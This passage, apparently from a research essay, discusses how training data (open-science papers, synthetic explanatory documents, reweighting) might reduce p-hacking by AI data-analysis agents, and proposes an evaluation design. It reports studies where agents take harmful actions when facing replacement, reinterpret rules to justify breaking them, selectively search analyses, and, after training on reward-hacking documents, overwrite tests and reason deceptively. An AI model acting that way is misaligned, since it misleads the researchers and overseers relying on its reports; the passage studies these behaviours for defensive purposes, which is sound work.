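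A developer who trains an agent on examples of reports with ten regressions faces the same ambiguity. The agent could learn to report every analysis that might change a reader's conclusion, or it could learn that good reports contain long tables. Documents that explain the practice might steer it toward the first lesson. The difference would matter on a task where a long table hides the agent's search through different analyses.

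Li and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, in which an email agent discovers that its company may replace it. For Qwen2.5-32B, documents plus fine-tuning reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Fine-tuning on conversations that included step-by-step reasoning, without the documents, reduced them only to 48%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the documents and to 14% without them. With enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B reached nearly the same result with or without the documents, so they may reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed without improving the final behaviour.

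The most direct test of whether explaining the reasons for rules helps compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets a rule to justify breaking it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misuse rate fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

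Policy misuse resembles what GPT-6-Luna did when it described a selective search as a "breadth check". An agent that knows only the rule "label exploratory analyses" can satisfy it by choosing a convenient label. If the agent has learned that the label is meant to let readers know how many chances there were to find a significant result, a convenient label is harder to justify. But detailed rules did nearly as well as explanations in some respects, so a thorough checklist for data analysis might achieve much of the benefit.

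Explanations also seem to need demonstrations. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models on documents that described its unusual rules. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that demonstrated four of the rules but not another four. After fine-tuning, the models used the demonstrated rules more often, but they used the others less often at every model size. A developer who explained ten good research practices and demonstrated only five might likewise make a model less likely to follow the other five.

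### Rewriting an example or changing its weight

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two kinds of intervention on the same training examples. They wanted models to decline questions that nobody can answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. To find the examples that mattered most, they used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would affect a chosen behaviour:

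I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on example z. The function f measures the behaviour, in this case the average log-probability the model gives to suitable refusals on 300 test questions. The gradients ∇ show how f and the loss respond to small changes in the parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one example gains weight. A positive score predicts that upweighting the example will make the model decline more often, and a negative score predicts the opposite.

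Luo and colleagues scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, then retrained the models after deleting one group, doubling its weight or rewriting its responses. The rewrites kept each question but replaced the answer with a short refusal or, for the opposite effect, a statement of willingness to answer.

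Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did no better, but rewriting the examples worked consistently. The largest model originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. It declined 63% after the team turned the lowest-scoring examples into refusals, and 50% after the team did the same to randomly chosen examples. The rankings also partly transferred between models, so a developer might use a small model to choose which examples to rewrite for a larger one.

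This is only a limited warning about reweighting, because the upweighted examples came from an ordinary fine-tuning collection and many did not demonstrate a good refusal. One compared two pieces of music. A developer who upweights registered reports chooses them because they show the desired practice, and may increase their weight far more than twofold. Upweighting can work when the text teaches the right skill, as it did in the experiment that doubled the weight on mathematics. But if a report leaves out the reason for a plan, training on that report more often cannot supply the reason.

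The study provides even less evidence about explanations, because its rewrites came from a pool of short, generic refusals. Its results support changing what an example teaches, whether or not the new version gives reasons. But as the largest model declined more questions, the share of its refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. In a second experiment on dangerous requests, one set of rewrites halved the model's score on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Crudely rewriting research papers could similarly produce a model that rejects real effects.

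### Turning a methods paragraph into an explanation

Suppose a registered report on the job-training trial contains this paragraph, invented here for illustration:

> The primary outcome is employment 12 months after random assignment, measured from payroll records. We will compare the groups using a linear regression that adjusts for age and previous employment, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The secondary outcomes are employment at 6 and 24 months and annual earnings.

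The paragraph states three decisions and gives no reason for any of them. A synthetic document, also invented, could use the first decision to explain the practice:

> Before opening the outcome data, the agent recorded employment at twelve months as its primary outcome. A colleague asked why it couldn't wait, since the trial had measured three other outcomes that might show the benefit more clearly. The agent answered that choosing an outcome after seeing the results would make a false positive more likely. If the programme did nothing, each outcome would still have a 5% chance of looking like a success, and the chance that at least one of the four did would be almost 19% if they were unrelated, and somewhat less if they were related. A reader who saw only the best one would think the risk was 5%. The result at twelve months was not significant (p = 0.21), but the result at six months was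 (p = 0.03). The agent reported the first as the answer to the trial's question and the second as something to test in a new study. It told the colleague that if the twelve-month records had been lost, it would have changed the primary outcome and told readers about the change, because that reason had nothing to do with which result looked better.

The researcher in the document is an AI agent, which addresses the concern that a model may treat papers as descriptions of what humans do. The agent keeps to the plan when the result is disappointing, so the document demonstrates good practice as well as explaining it. It also describes when departing from the plan would be acceptable.

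Such exceptions matter because models can learn a pattern too broadly. Google DeepMind's team once trained a model on examples in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification on questions like "What is 1+1?" If every synthetic document ended with an agent keeping to its plan, a model might keep to a plan with an obvious error.

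*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) includes two test tasks in which a user asks a model to remove the same three samples because of contamination, and removing them moves the p-value from above 0.05 to below it. In one task, the lab notebook does not mention contamination and the analysis plan does not list it as a reason for exclusion. In the other, someone recorded the contamination when it happened and the plan allows the exclusion. The simple rule "never remove data after seeing the result" gives the wrong answer on the second task, but a model that understands why the record matters could handle both.

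Rewriting also produces more text from the small supply of papers. If each of the 483 registered reports that Chambers and Tzavella counted provided five decisions, and each decision led to ten 800-token documents, there would be about 19 million tokens. That is four times the estimated length of the original reports and over six times that of Anthropic's advice set. Variety would not increase as much as length, because a few reasons would recur throughout.

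Anthropic's procedure offers some ways to vary the text. A model lists types of document, divides them into subtypes, and drafts several documents for each subtype. It then rewrites and scores the drafts, and the developer discards those that score badly. The model is instructed not to invent facts about the real world, so a document about a real registered report would have to avoid attributing invented motives or results to its authors. A developer could instead make the studies openly fictional and keep only the logic of the original decisions.

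### Recitation, opinions and artificial text

A model trained on such documents might learn to recite the explanation without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of document text, and more text could have improved both scores separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests they did not fully apply the description to themselves.

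Google DeepMind's early models were a clearer example of the problem, because they could list the desired traits but did not reliably display them in conversation. The gap between what a model could say and how it behaved was even wider in Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment. That model also applied its new view to related tasks, but it still became more misaligned in later training. Explanations that fit a model's existing knowledge may work better than those documents did.

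In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide more hopeful evidence about teaching facts. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents about each of 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way generally used the new information in practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven, as well as repeating it when asked. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model taught a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could call it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The arithmetic of multiple testing is true and consistent with what models have already learned, which should make it easier to teach, although using a fact in a task is still easier than giving up a result that the user wants.

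Synthetic documents can also pass on their author's opinions. The cheese experiment shows how easily a developer can attach different values to the same behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give unplanned analyses, and a developer who distrusts all exploration could write persuasive documents that teach a model to dismiss it. Published papers contain opinions too, but they come from thousands of authors, while one prompt and one model might produce an entire synthetic collection. The model that writes the documents may also have flaws. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write its advice set partly because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour the team wanted to remove. Since even Claude Opus 5.5 searched selectively in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, a developer would need human methodologists to check what such a model wrote about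 p-hacking.

A capable model might also recognize the documents as artificial and treat them as a description of what its developer wants to see. In an online discussion of model spec midtraining, someone who was apparently one of Li and colleagues accepted that this could happen and suggested making the documents more realistic and varied. Slocum and colleagues tested a related case by telling their models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This reduced belief in the false claims only slightly. But those models were weaker than current ones and had no reason to hide what they believed.

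### From ethical dilemmas to data analysis

Anthropic's tests present a choice that is easy to recognize as wrong once the model considers it, such as blackmail, which is a single act with an obvious victim. P-hacking is harder to recognize because it can consist of ten regressions that are each defensible, and the harm comes from what the report leaves out. Training a model to reason about ethical dilemmas might not help if it doesn't notice the dilemma. Documents about research practice would therefore have to teach the model to recognize p-hacking as well as explain why it is wrong, for instance by following an agent from its first null result to the point where it stops checking its analysis and starts searching for one that gives a better result.

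The rewards differ too. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating. Post-training that rewards clear, positive findings would encourage cheating in data analysis. The model might then learn to explain very well why researchers fix the primary outcome in advance, and still choose its own outcome after seeing the results.

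## What preregistered, replication and critical papers would teach a model

Whether developers need to write new explanations depends partly on what the existing papers contain. The case for reweighting depends on the papers demonstrating good practice. The case for instructions and later training depends on models having already learned what the papers could teach, and the case for explanations depends on the papers leaving out the reasons. Each of these assumptions fits some open-science papers better than others. Claims about what a model would learn from these papers are mostly inferences from their content.

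### Registered reports and the frequency of failed hypotheses

The contrast between formats in psychology mentioned earlier comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

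A text predictor learns such frequencies directly. During training, the penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When an article reports a null result, the penalty is 4.6 bits if the model gave that result a 4% probability, and 0.8 bits if it gave it 56%. But the penalty for a whole article is thousands of bits, mostly from its topic, vocabulary and phrasing. The direction of the main result adds very little to this total, so the model may learn the typical wording of registered reports before it learns how often they report null results.

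A model could also learn separate reporting habits for registered reports and ordinary articles. Registered reports usually announce their format, so the model can learn to expect many null results after that announcement and few everywhere else. An agent writing up the job-training trial as an ordinary article would then follow the habit for ordinary articles. Source tags carry the same risk. A developer could delete the announcement from some of the reports before training, so that the model links their style of reporting to research in general, but this is untested.

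Registered reports also seem to be better papers. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues, in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles on 19 criteria. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals. The researchers rated the question and methods before reading the results. On average, they rated the registered reports higher on every criterion, by a wide margin for the rigour of the methods and analysis and by a narrow one for novelty.

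The center promotes the format and employed both lead authors at some point, so independent confirmation would be useful. The study was also observational, so the ratings could be explained by careful researchers being more likely to choose the format. That matters less for training than for science policy, because a model can learn from a well-designed study regardless of why the researchers were careful. The reviewers judged written papers, so the differences they noticed are also available to a model trained on the text.

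However, if reviewers ask for a flaw in the plan to be fixed, the published article contains the corrected plan but usually omits the original flaw and the reviewer's argument against it. Training on such an article gives a model an example of a sound design, but not of how someone found the flaw in the earlier version.

### Preregistered studies and the wording of a plan

Preregistered studies are more common than registered reports, but they differ less from ordinary papers. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to code 101,475 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. The model missed fewer features than trained graduate students did on a sample with expert-checked answers. The table shows what the abstracts of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference reported.

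| Statistical articles | Number | At least one null result | Only null results | At least one significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39,820 | 18% | 1.7% | 94% |
| Data or code available | 13,212 | 19% | 2.2% | 93% |
| Experiments | 5,227 | 28% | 3.1% | 95% |
| Preregistered | 1,098 | 39% | 6.3% | 93% |

To estimate how many null results are missing, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true and that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time. About 80% of tests should then give null results. If a study runs five independent tests, the chance that all five give null results is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but just 1.7% of abstracts report only null results. On these assumptions, a study with five null results has about a 4% chance of being published with an abstract that mentions any of them. The estimate varies with the assumptions,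 but the gap between expected and reported null results remained large under every reasonable alternative the team tried.

Preregistered articles close a small part of that gap. They are more than three times as likely to report only null results, but 93% still highlight a significant result. The larger difference is in mixed abstracts, which report both kinds of result and appear in about 33% of preregistered articles and 16% of all articles. Mixed abstracts may be the most useful examples for a model, because they show authors reporting their failures alongside a success. Part of the difference probably comes from experiments, which report more null results anyway. Briggs and colleagues warn that requiring preregistration might not make other authors report the same way.

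Articles that share data or code report results much like those of other articles. Adding them to the upweighted class, suggested earlier as one way to stretch a small supply, would give a model more material to check but would hardly change the results it is trained on.

A non-significant result does not by itself show that an effect is absent. To claim that, researchers need enough data to rule out any effect large enough to matter. Only 0.42% of all the abstracts made such a claim, and 0.64% of the preregistered ones, which is about seven articles. In the experiment by Balani and Panda, a model under pressure to find significance called an inconclusive small study a credible null. Training on more preregistered political science would give a model very few examples of how to avoid that mistake.

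"Preregistered" covers plans of very different quality. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials before the trials ended, but only 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan, which states the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. The American Economic Association's registry makes the plan optional and does not vet it.

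Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking by comparing the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold. A surplus just above suggests that researchers or journals selected for significance, though the test cannot distinguish between the two. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced the surplus, but registered studies with a plan had a smaller surplus, at least around the 5% threshold. Because researchers chose whether to write a plan, the plan may not be the cause, and the team warns that the link might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

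A developer should therefore check whether a paper has a plan, not just whether it uses the word "preregistered". The standard sentence in economics articles gives a registration number and is the same whether or not a plan exists. A model trained on many such articles would learn to write that sentence.

Preregistrations in psychology normally include a plan, but authors often depart from it. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added a new one.

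Some departures from a preregistered plan are sensible, and they are harmless when authors disclose them. Undisclosed departures make an article misleading training text, because it presents the study as preregistered but reports work that didn't follow the plan.

### When honest and selective papers read the same

Suppose two teams study the job-training programme. One registers employment at twelve months as its outcome, tests only that, and finds p = 0.03. The other registers only "employment", tests four follow-up dates, and reports only the twelve-month result, also p = 0.03. Both articles could truthfully say "We preregistered employment as the primary outcome", and the rest of their text could be identical.

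Training loss depends only on a document's words and its weight. If one team kept to its planned analysis and another searched through many analyses for a result, but their articles were identical, no choice of weights could make a model learn from the first team's restraint and ignore the second team's search. Reweighting therefore helps only to the extent that honest and selective papers differ in their text, as they do in their overall share of null results.

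A published article can omit much of a study without its readers being able to tell. Brodeur and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues on a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers and keeps the original questionnaires. About 40% of the published studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome.

A retracted paper shows that research labelled as preregistered may not have been conducted that way. Protzko and colleagues (2023) published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to UC Santa Barbara, one of the four universities involved, the team spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings with preregistration and large samples. The article presented its high replication rate as a reason for confidence in these methods. Its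 authors included well-known advocates of open science, among them the director of the Center for Open Science.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had not originally set out to measure replicability, and that its analyses of replicability were not preregistered, although the article claimed they were. The original plan was to study whether simply investigating an effect changes it. The journal retracted the article after investigating for more than seven months. Its notice, as quoted by Jessica Hullman (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, cited "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the reasons.

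Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper during the investigation, also looked for the pilot studies' preregistrations and found only a handful. The critics and the authors disagree about how serious the failings were and how they arose. The main analyses were not preregistered, so the case is not evidence that preregistration fails.

A text search for open-science papers would almost certainly have selected this article for extra weight. A classifier trained on such papers would probably rate it highly too, because it describes good practices at length and praises them. Critics found the problem only by comparing the article with the project's files. A model trained on the article, the files, the critique and the retraction notice together could learn to make that comparison. Training on the article alone would teach it that one can claim to have planned an analysis without having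 done so.

### Replication reports and the reliability of published claims

A model can learn from replication reports how often claims of a certain kind hold up, which it can't learn from the original articles. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) count 190 claims from six replication efforts in the social and behavioural sciences, of which 90 (47%) replicated. This is not the rate for published claims in general, because replicators choose which claims to test and may prefer surprising ones.

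The same paper mentions a large-sample review of 18 hypotheses that linked particular genes to depression. The review supported none of them, although more than 1,000 articles had investigated the genes' effects. If a developer gave the review a weight of 50 and all the papers were equally long, the older articles would still outweigh it by 20 to 1. A model's answers don't depend only on the number of documents on each side, and a review that explains why the earlier studies failed might have more influence than its share suggests. But for any single topic, a modest weight may not make up for many false positives.

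Besides distrust, replications could teach a model to look for the conditions an effect depends on. *Registered Reports*, an early article about the format, argues that a well-powered replication with a negative result can reveal the limits of a real effect. If the job-training programme raised employment in one city but not in another, the difference might lie in the local labour market. A model that learned to reason this way would look for such conditions before declaring the first study false.

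Replication papers show less about how to make a plan, because replicators take the hypothesis, the outcome and often the statistical test from the original study. Their reports are good examples of keeping to a fixed analysis, but the agent in the job-training example has to choose one. Robustness studies, in which researchers reanalyse the same data in different ways, are closer to what that agent should write because they report the whole range of results, much as an honest report would include all ten regressions.

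### Critiques and the risk of teaching what they condemn

Methodological critiques are the best source for learning to detect errors, because the critic names the flaw and shows how to find it. For example, an essay on questionable research practices by the Replication Index, a website on the credibility of psychology, considers an article with seven significant results in seven tests. If each test had a 57% chance of detecting its effect, a generous assumption for those studies, the chance of seven successes would be 0.57⁷, or about 2%. An unbroken run of successes can therefore be a warning sign even when each result looks sound. Someone who learned this from one article could apply it to others.

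Critics select their results too. The Replication Index essay notes that a critic might test many papers and publish a comment only when the test finds a problem. Each critique may be valid, but together the published critiques overstate how often papers fail. A model trained on many critiques and few audits that found no problems might learn to doubt every result, much as one model explained away a real effect when told to look only for weaknesses.

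A more direct danger is that critical papers could teach a model to p-hack, because they have to describe p-hacking to condemn it, and many add that it is common. Anthropic tested a similar problem in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) by training models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set described Claude as a model that reward hacks, and the other as a model that does not. Neither set demonstrated how to reward hack.

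The models trained on the first set became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check their code. The models trained on the second set stayed the same or improved. Later training similar to that of commercial models removed the most serious behaviour, but the models still differed slightly in how much they pursued reward.

Descriptions of bad conduct can therefore encourage it, even without instructions. Critiques are only loosely comparable, because they describe human researchers and disapprove of what they do. The result still suggests that a developer should worry more about claims that bad conduct is normal than about technical detail. Current models already know how p-hacking works, so a list of twelve methods adds little, but hundreds of documents that begin by saying most researchers p-hack might have more effect.

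Another experiment provides contrary evidence. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Training on more toxic text made the models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Up to a point, models trained on some toxic text were less toxic after suppression than models trained on clean text, and they kept more of their general ability. Tice and colleagues saw a similar pattern after post-training in their model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI.

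These results are consistent if the effect of the text depends on the training that follows. Bad examples can worsen a model's default behavior and still make later correction more effective. Accounts of misconduct might therefore benefit a developer who plans to train the model on research conduct afterward, but a developer with no such plan should be cautious about them.

Toxic language is also visible in the text, whereas undisclosed p-hacking isn't until a critique points it out. The useful bad examples of research conduct are therefore the ones that somebody has exposed, ideally with a corrected analysis next to the original.

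### Documents that record the search

Other documents from the same projects show decisions that the finished papers leave out.

| Document | What a model could learn from it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dated analysis plan | Which choices came before the data | Whether the authors kept to it |
| Log of departures | When and why the authors changed the plan | Changes that they did not record |
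| Code with its version history | Analyses that the authors tried and dropped | Work done before the first saved version |
| Peer review reports | How an expert finds a flaw in a draft | Most reports, because journals keep them private |

A log of departures could be especially useful, because it shows restraint and flexibility together. An entry for the job-training trial, invented here for illustration, might read:

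> We planned to exclude participants without payroll records, but 9% of the records were missing, so we used those participants' survey answers instead. We decided this before comparing the groups. The result was p = 0.21 under the original rule and p = 0.18 under the new one.

When a paper discloses departures from its plan, a reader can see what changed, when it changed and whether the change affected the conclusion. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, report that they expected more than 400 articles and about 20,000 test statistics but ended up with 314 and 15,992. They also tell readers to treat their study as exploratory, because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before running any analyses. Such admissions are rare in economics, which has no norm that authors must disclose departures from a plan, although many psychology journals have one.

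Brodeur and colleagues cite a proposal by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) that would produce many similar documents. Researchers would publish a short report that fills in the original plan as far as possible, alongside a full paper that could depart from it. Training a model on both could teach it which findings came from the plan and which came later.

A developer could use only part of this material, because some of it isn't available. In 2018, Hardwicke and colleagues found that only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted registered reports required authors to make the approved protocol public, though far more do now. More authors also share their code. Briggs and colleagues found that the proportion of statistical articles in political science with replication files rose from around 10% to 50% between 2010 and 2024. But authors normally share only a final script that reproduces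 the published tables, so the discarded regressions are missing from the code as well as the article.

Peer review reports can contain warnings that don't appear in the published paper. Hullman notes that two reviewers of the Protzko paper asked at length about the missing details on the pilot studies before the journal accepted it.

Coding agents may eventually provide the best training material. Human researchers rarely record everything they try, but an agent's transcript can contain every regression it ran. Developers could collect transcripts in which the final report accurately describes the analyses the agent ran, or have experts correct reports that don't. They would need to check each agent's account of its analyses against the code it ran.

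### The dispute over preregistration

Some methodologists doubt that preregistration deserves the attention it gets. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that weak theory is the deeper problem in psychology. Researchers can learn about a theory from a statistical test only if the theory clearly implies the result they are testing for. If it doesn't, preregistering the test will not help. A researcher could preregister that job training raises employment at twelve months, find exactly that, and still not know why it happened or whether it would happen elsewhere.

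Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform*, dispute the statistical argument for preregistration. They argue that an inference can remain valid when the analyst looks at the data before choosing an analysis, if the calculation accounts for how the choice was made. For example, if an analyst always reports whichever of two independent outcomes has the smaller p-value, a significance threshold of 1 − √0.95, or about 0.025, keeps the false-positive rate at 5% without preregistration. Preregistration also doesn't guarantee a valid inference, because researchers can register a bad test.

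Defenders can accept both points. According to a commenter on Hullman's post, they usually reply that preregistration is a tool for a specific problem and was never meant to fix science by itself. The commenter adds that it can improve good science but can't make bad science good. Preregistration may still help indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run a sloppy study if they can't easily get a strong result from it.

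The reply to Devezer and colleagues is that the corrected threshold can make an unplanned analysis valid in principle, but only if the analyst can state the selection rule, including what they would have done with different data. People are often unsure what they would have done, and Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' own corrections did not restore valid error rates. A plan makes an analysis easier to verify because it fixes the rule in advance and lets other people check it.

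Hullman is more critical than most defenders. After the Protzko affair, she came to think that some open science advocacy does harm because it suggests that a study is sound if it follows a few simple rituals. A model could learn the same shortcut if most of the upweighted papers present preregistration as a sign of quality. It may then treat any study described as preregistered as reliable, and may describe its own work as preregistered after saving a plan that rules nothing out.

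Brodeur and colleagues note that a thorough plan takes a lot of time to write, especially for junior researchers with little help. This objection applies less to agents, which can write a thousand words of plan in moments, as Claude Code did in the immigration study. But plans written so quickly can lack substance, and an agent could write several and keep the one that fits the results, unless someone else holds the dated copy.

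The dispute is also relevant to the worry that reweighting would bias a model toward null results. A model trained only on registered reports might treat every unplanned finding as false and every failed hypothesis as a sign of honesty. Preregistered studies are less likely to have this effect, since nearly all of those in political science still report a significant result. It would also help to include examples in which a careful analysis finds a real effect or an unplanned result holds up in new data.

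The papers by Szollosi, Devezer and their colleagues are methodological critiques, so they belong in the open-science literature as defined here. A classifier trained to find papers that favour preregistration would miss them. If a developer includes them, the model will at least be trained on arguments between researchers about when a plan is needed and what it can't do, questions that most registered reports treat as settled.

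## How to measure a change in research conduct

No published experiment appears to have compared how otherwise identical models analyse data after training on different shares of open-science papers. The results of such an experiment would be easy to misread, so its design has to distinguish between several reasons a model might report fewer false positives. The model might weigh evidence better, be less likely to report any finding, detect that it is being tested, or come from a training run that happened to turn out well.

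### Four training mixtures

The developer makes copies of one pretrained model and midtrains each on a different set of scientific papers, keeping the rest of the midtraining stage the same. All the copies then go through the same post-training.

| Arm | Scientific papers in midtraining |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The usual mix |
| Open science | Open-science papers, upweighted to 1% of the stage |
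| Matched standard | Ordinary papers of the same fields, dates and lengths, upweighted equally |
| Norms removed | The same open-science papers without explicit statements of how to do research |

If the open-science models behave better than the unchanged ones, the new mixture probably changed something, but the cause could be extra psychology, more recent papers or the repetition of a small set of documents. The most important comparison for the proposal is with the matched standard arm. It rules out these explanations if both sets of upweighted papers have the same number of unique tokens and the models make the same number of passes over them. In every arm, the upweighted papers replace other scientific papers.

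The norms-removed arm tests whether models improve without the papers' explicit statements about how to do research. A language model could delete sentences like "Preregistration prevents selective reporting" and keep sentences like "We registered employment at twelve months as the primary outcome", and people could check a sample of its edits. If the improvement remains, the models learned from the practice the papers demonstrate. If it disappears, the explicit statements were necessary, and a developer might supply them more easily in synthetic documents. Deletion shortens the papers, so this arm needs a few more of them to reach the same share. Critiques consist largely of statements about how to do research, so little of them would remain. It is probably best to leave them out of both open-science arms and test them separately.

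These comparisons do not rule out that the models learned only to expect null results. Choosing ordinary papers whose results match those of the open-science papers would help, but few ordinary papers report only null results. The developer could instead drop open-science papers with null results until the rest support their main hypothesis as often as ordinary papers do. At the rates reported for psychology, that would discard more than half of the registered reports. If training on the full set lowered false positives and training on the reduced set did not, the models probably learned only to expect null results.

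### Five outcomes

Each trained model then works as an agent on many data sets, some with no effect and some with an effect of known size.

The false-positive rate is the share of data sets without an effect on which the agent's report claims one. A researcher can make such data from a real job-training trial by shuffling the record of who received the training, which breaks its link with employment and leaves everything else intact. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled every column independently. They also varied the strength of the signal by replacing the real outcome with a prediction plus noise, so that the signal explained 0, 1 or 10% of the variation.

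Data without an effect can still contain patterns. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) asked four agents to find predictors of simulated monthly investment returns. One version of the simulation drew its random shocks from a limited pool, so some sequences recurred, and some of the agents' forecasting models used these repeats to make predictions. Liu therefore based the main error rates on freshly generated shocks. Even a sound simulation can produce samples that appear to contain a signal by chance, so researchers should run a fixed conventional test on the same data for comparison. Liu's test had a nominal error rate of 5% but gave false positives on 8% of the 110 samples without a signal.

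A model that never reports an effect has no false positives, so the experiment must also measure how often each model detects real effects. Liu told three commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no signal at the 5% level, after accounting for every analysis they had tried. Their false-positive rates fell to between 0 and 3%, but they also missed more real signals. Claude Opus 5.5 detected the strongest signal 45% of the time, down from 74%, and GPT-6.1 Sol detected it 6% of the time, down from 59%. A conventional test with about the same false-positive rate as Opus detected it 39% of the time, so Opus could still judge evidence. A test with a 1% false-positive rate detected it 25% of the time, compared with Sol's 6%, which suggests that Sol had mostly stopped reporting effects.

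Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, offers a rough way to separate better judgement from caution. Assume that the agent places the evidence on a single scale, that the values follow a normal distribution which shifts upward when an effect exists, and that the agent reports an effect above some threshold. Its ability to tell effects from noise is then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate),

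where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. An agent with 70% detection and 15% false positives has d′ = 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.56. If it merely raises its threshold until false positives fall to 10%, d′ stays the same and detection falls to about 61%. A reweighted model with 10% false positives has therefore improved only if it detects clearly more than 61% of the real effects.

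Estimate inflation is the amount by which reports exaggerate real effects. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, call an exaggerated effect with the correct sign a Type M error, and a significant effect with the wrong sign a Type S error. Some exaggeration occurs even in honest work. If job training raises employment by 2 percentage points and the standard error is also 2, a positive estimate must be about 4 points or more to be significant, which is at least about double the true effect. To isolate the inflation the agent adds, the researcher should compare the agent's headline estimate with the estimate from one fixed analysis of the same data, and average the difference over all data sets, whether or not the result was significant.

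To compare the number of analyses an agent runs with the number it reports, the researcher logs every regression using software outside the agent's control. An agent that runs ten regressions and reports one has disclosed 10% of its analyses. The researcher has to set the counting rules beforehand. Rerunning a regression after correcting a coding error would not count as a new analysis, but rerunning it with different control variables would.

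Measuring undisclosed departures from a plan requires a plan to compare against. In some tasks, the agent would receive a dated plan with a gap, such as an outcome with many missing records. In others, the researcher would check whether the agent writes a plan before it opens the outcome data. The measure counts only changes that the agent's report leaves out, so an agent that corrects a faulty plan and discloses the correction scores as well as one that had no reason to change anything.

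### Questionnaires and logs

The models should also answer questions about research practice, such as whether an analyst may switch outcomes after seeing the results. The open-science models will probably do better on these whether or not their conduct changes, so the researcher should report these scores separately and never average them with the scores for logged conduct.

Agents' statements about their own analyses are also a poor substitute for the logs. Rewolinski and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex repeatedly on 11 data sets and found that its stated confidence corresponded poorly to how stable its conclusions were. In Liu's main experiment, an agent's yes-or-no verdict predicted its forecast's success almost as well alone as it did when combined with the probability the agent gave for that success.

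Logs from ordinary use can supplement the simulated tasks. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyse online experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results. Nobody knows the true effect in such experiments, so an audit can measure conduct but not the false-positive rate.

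### How many runs and how many models

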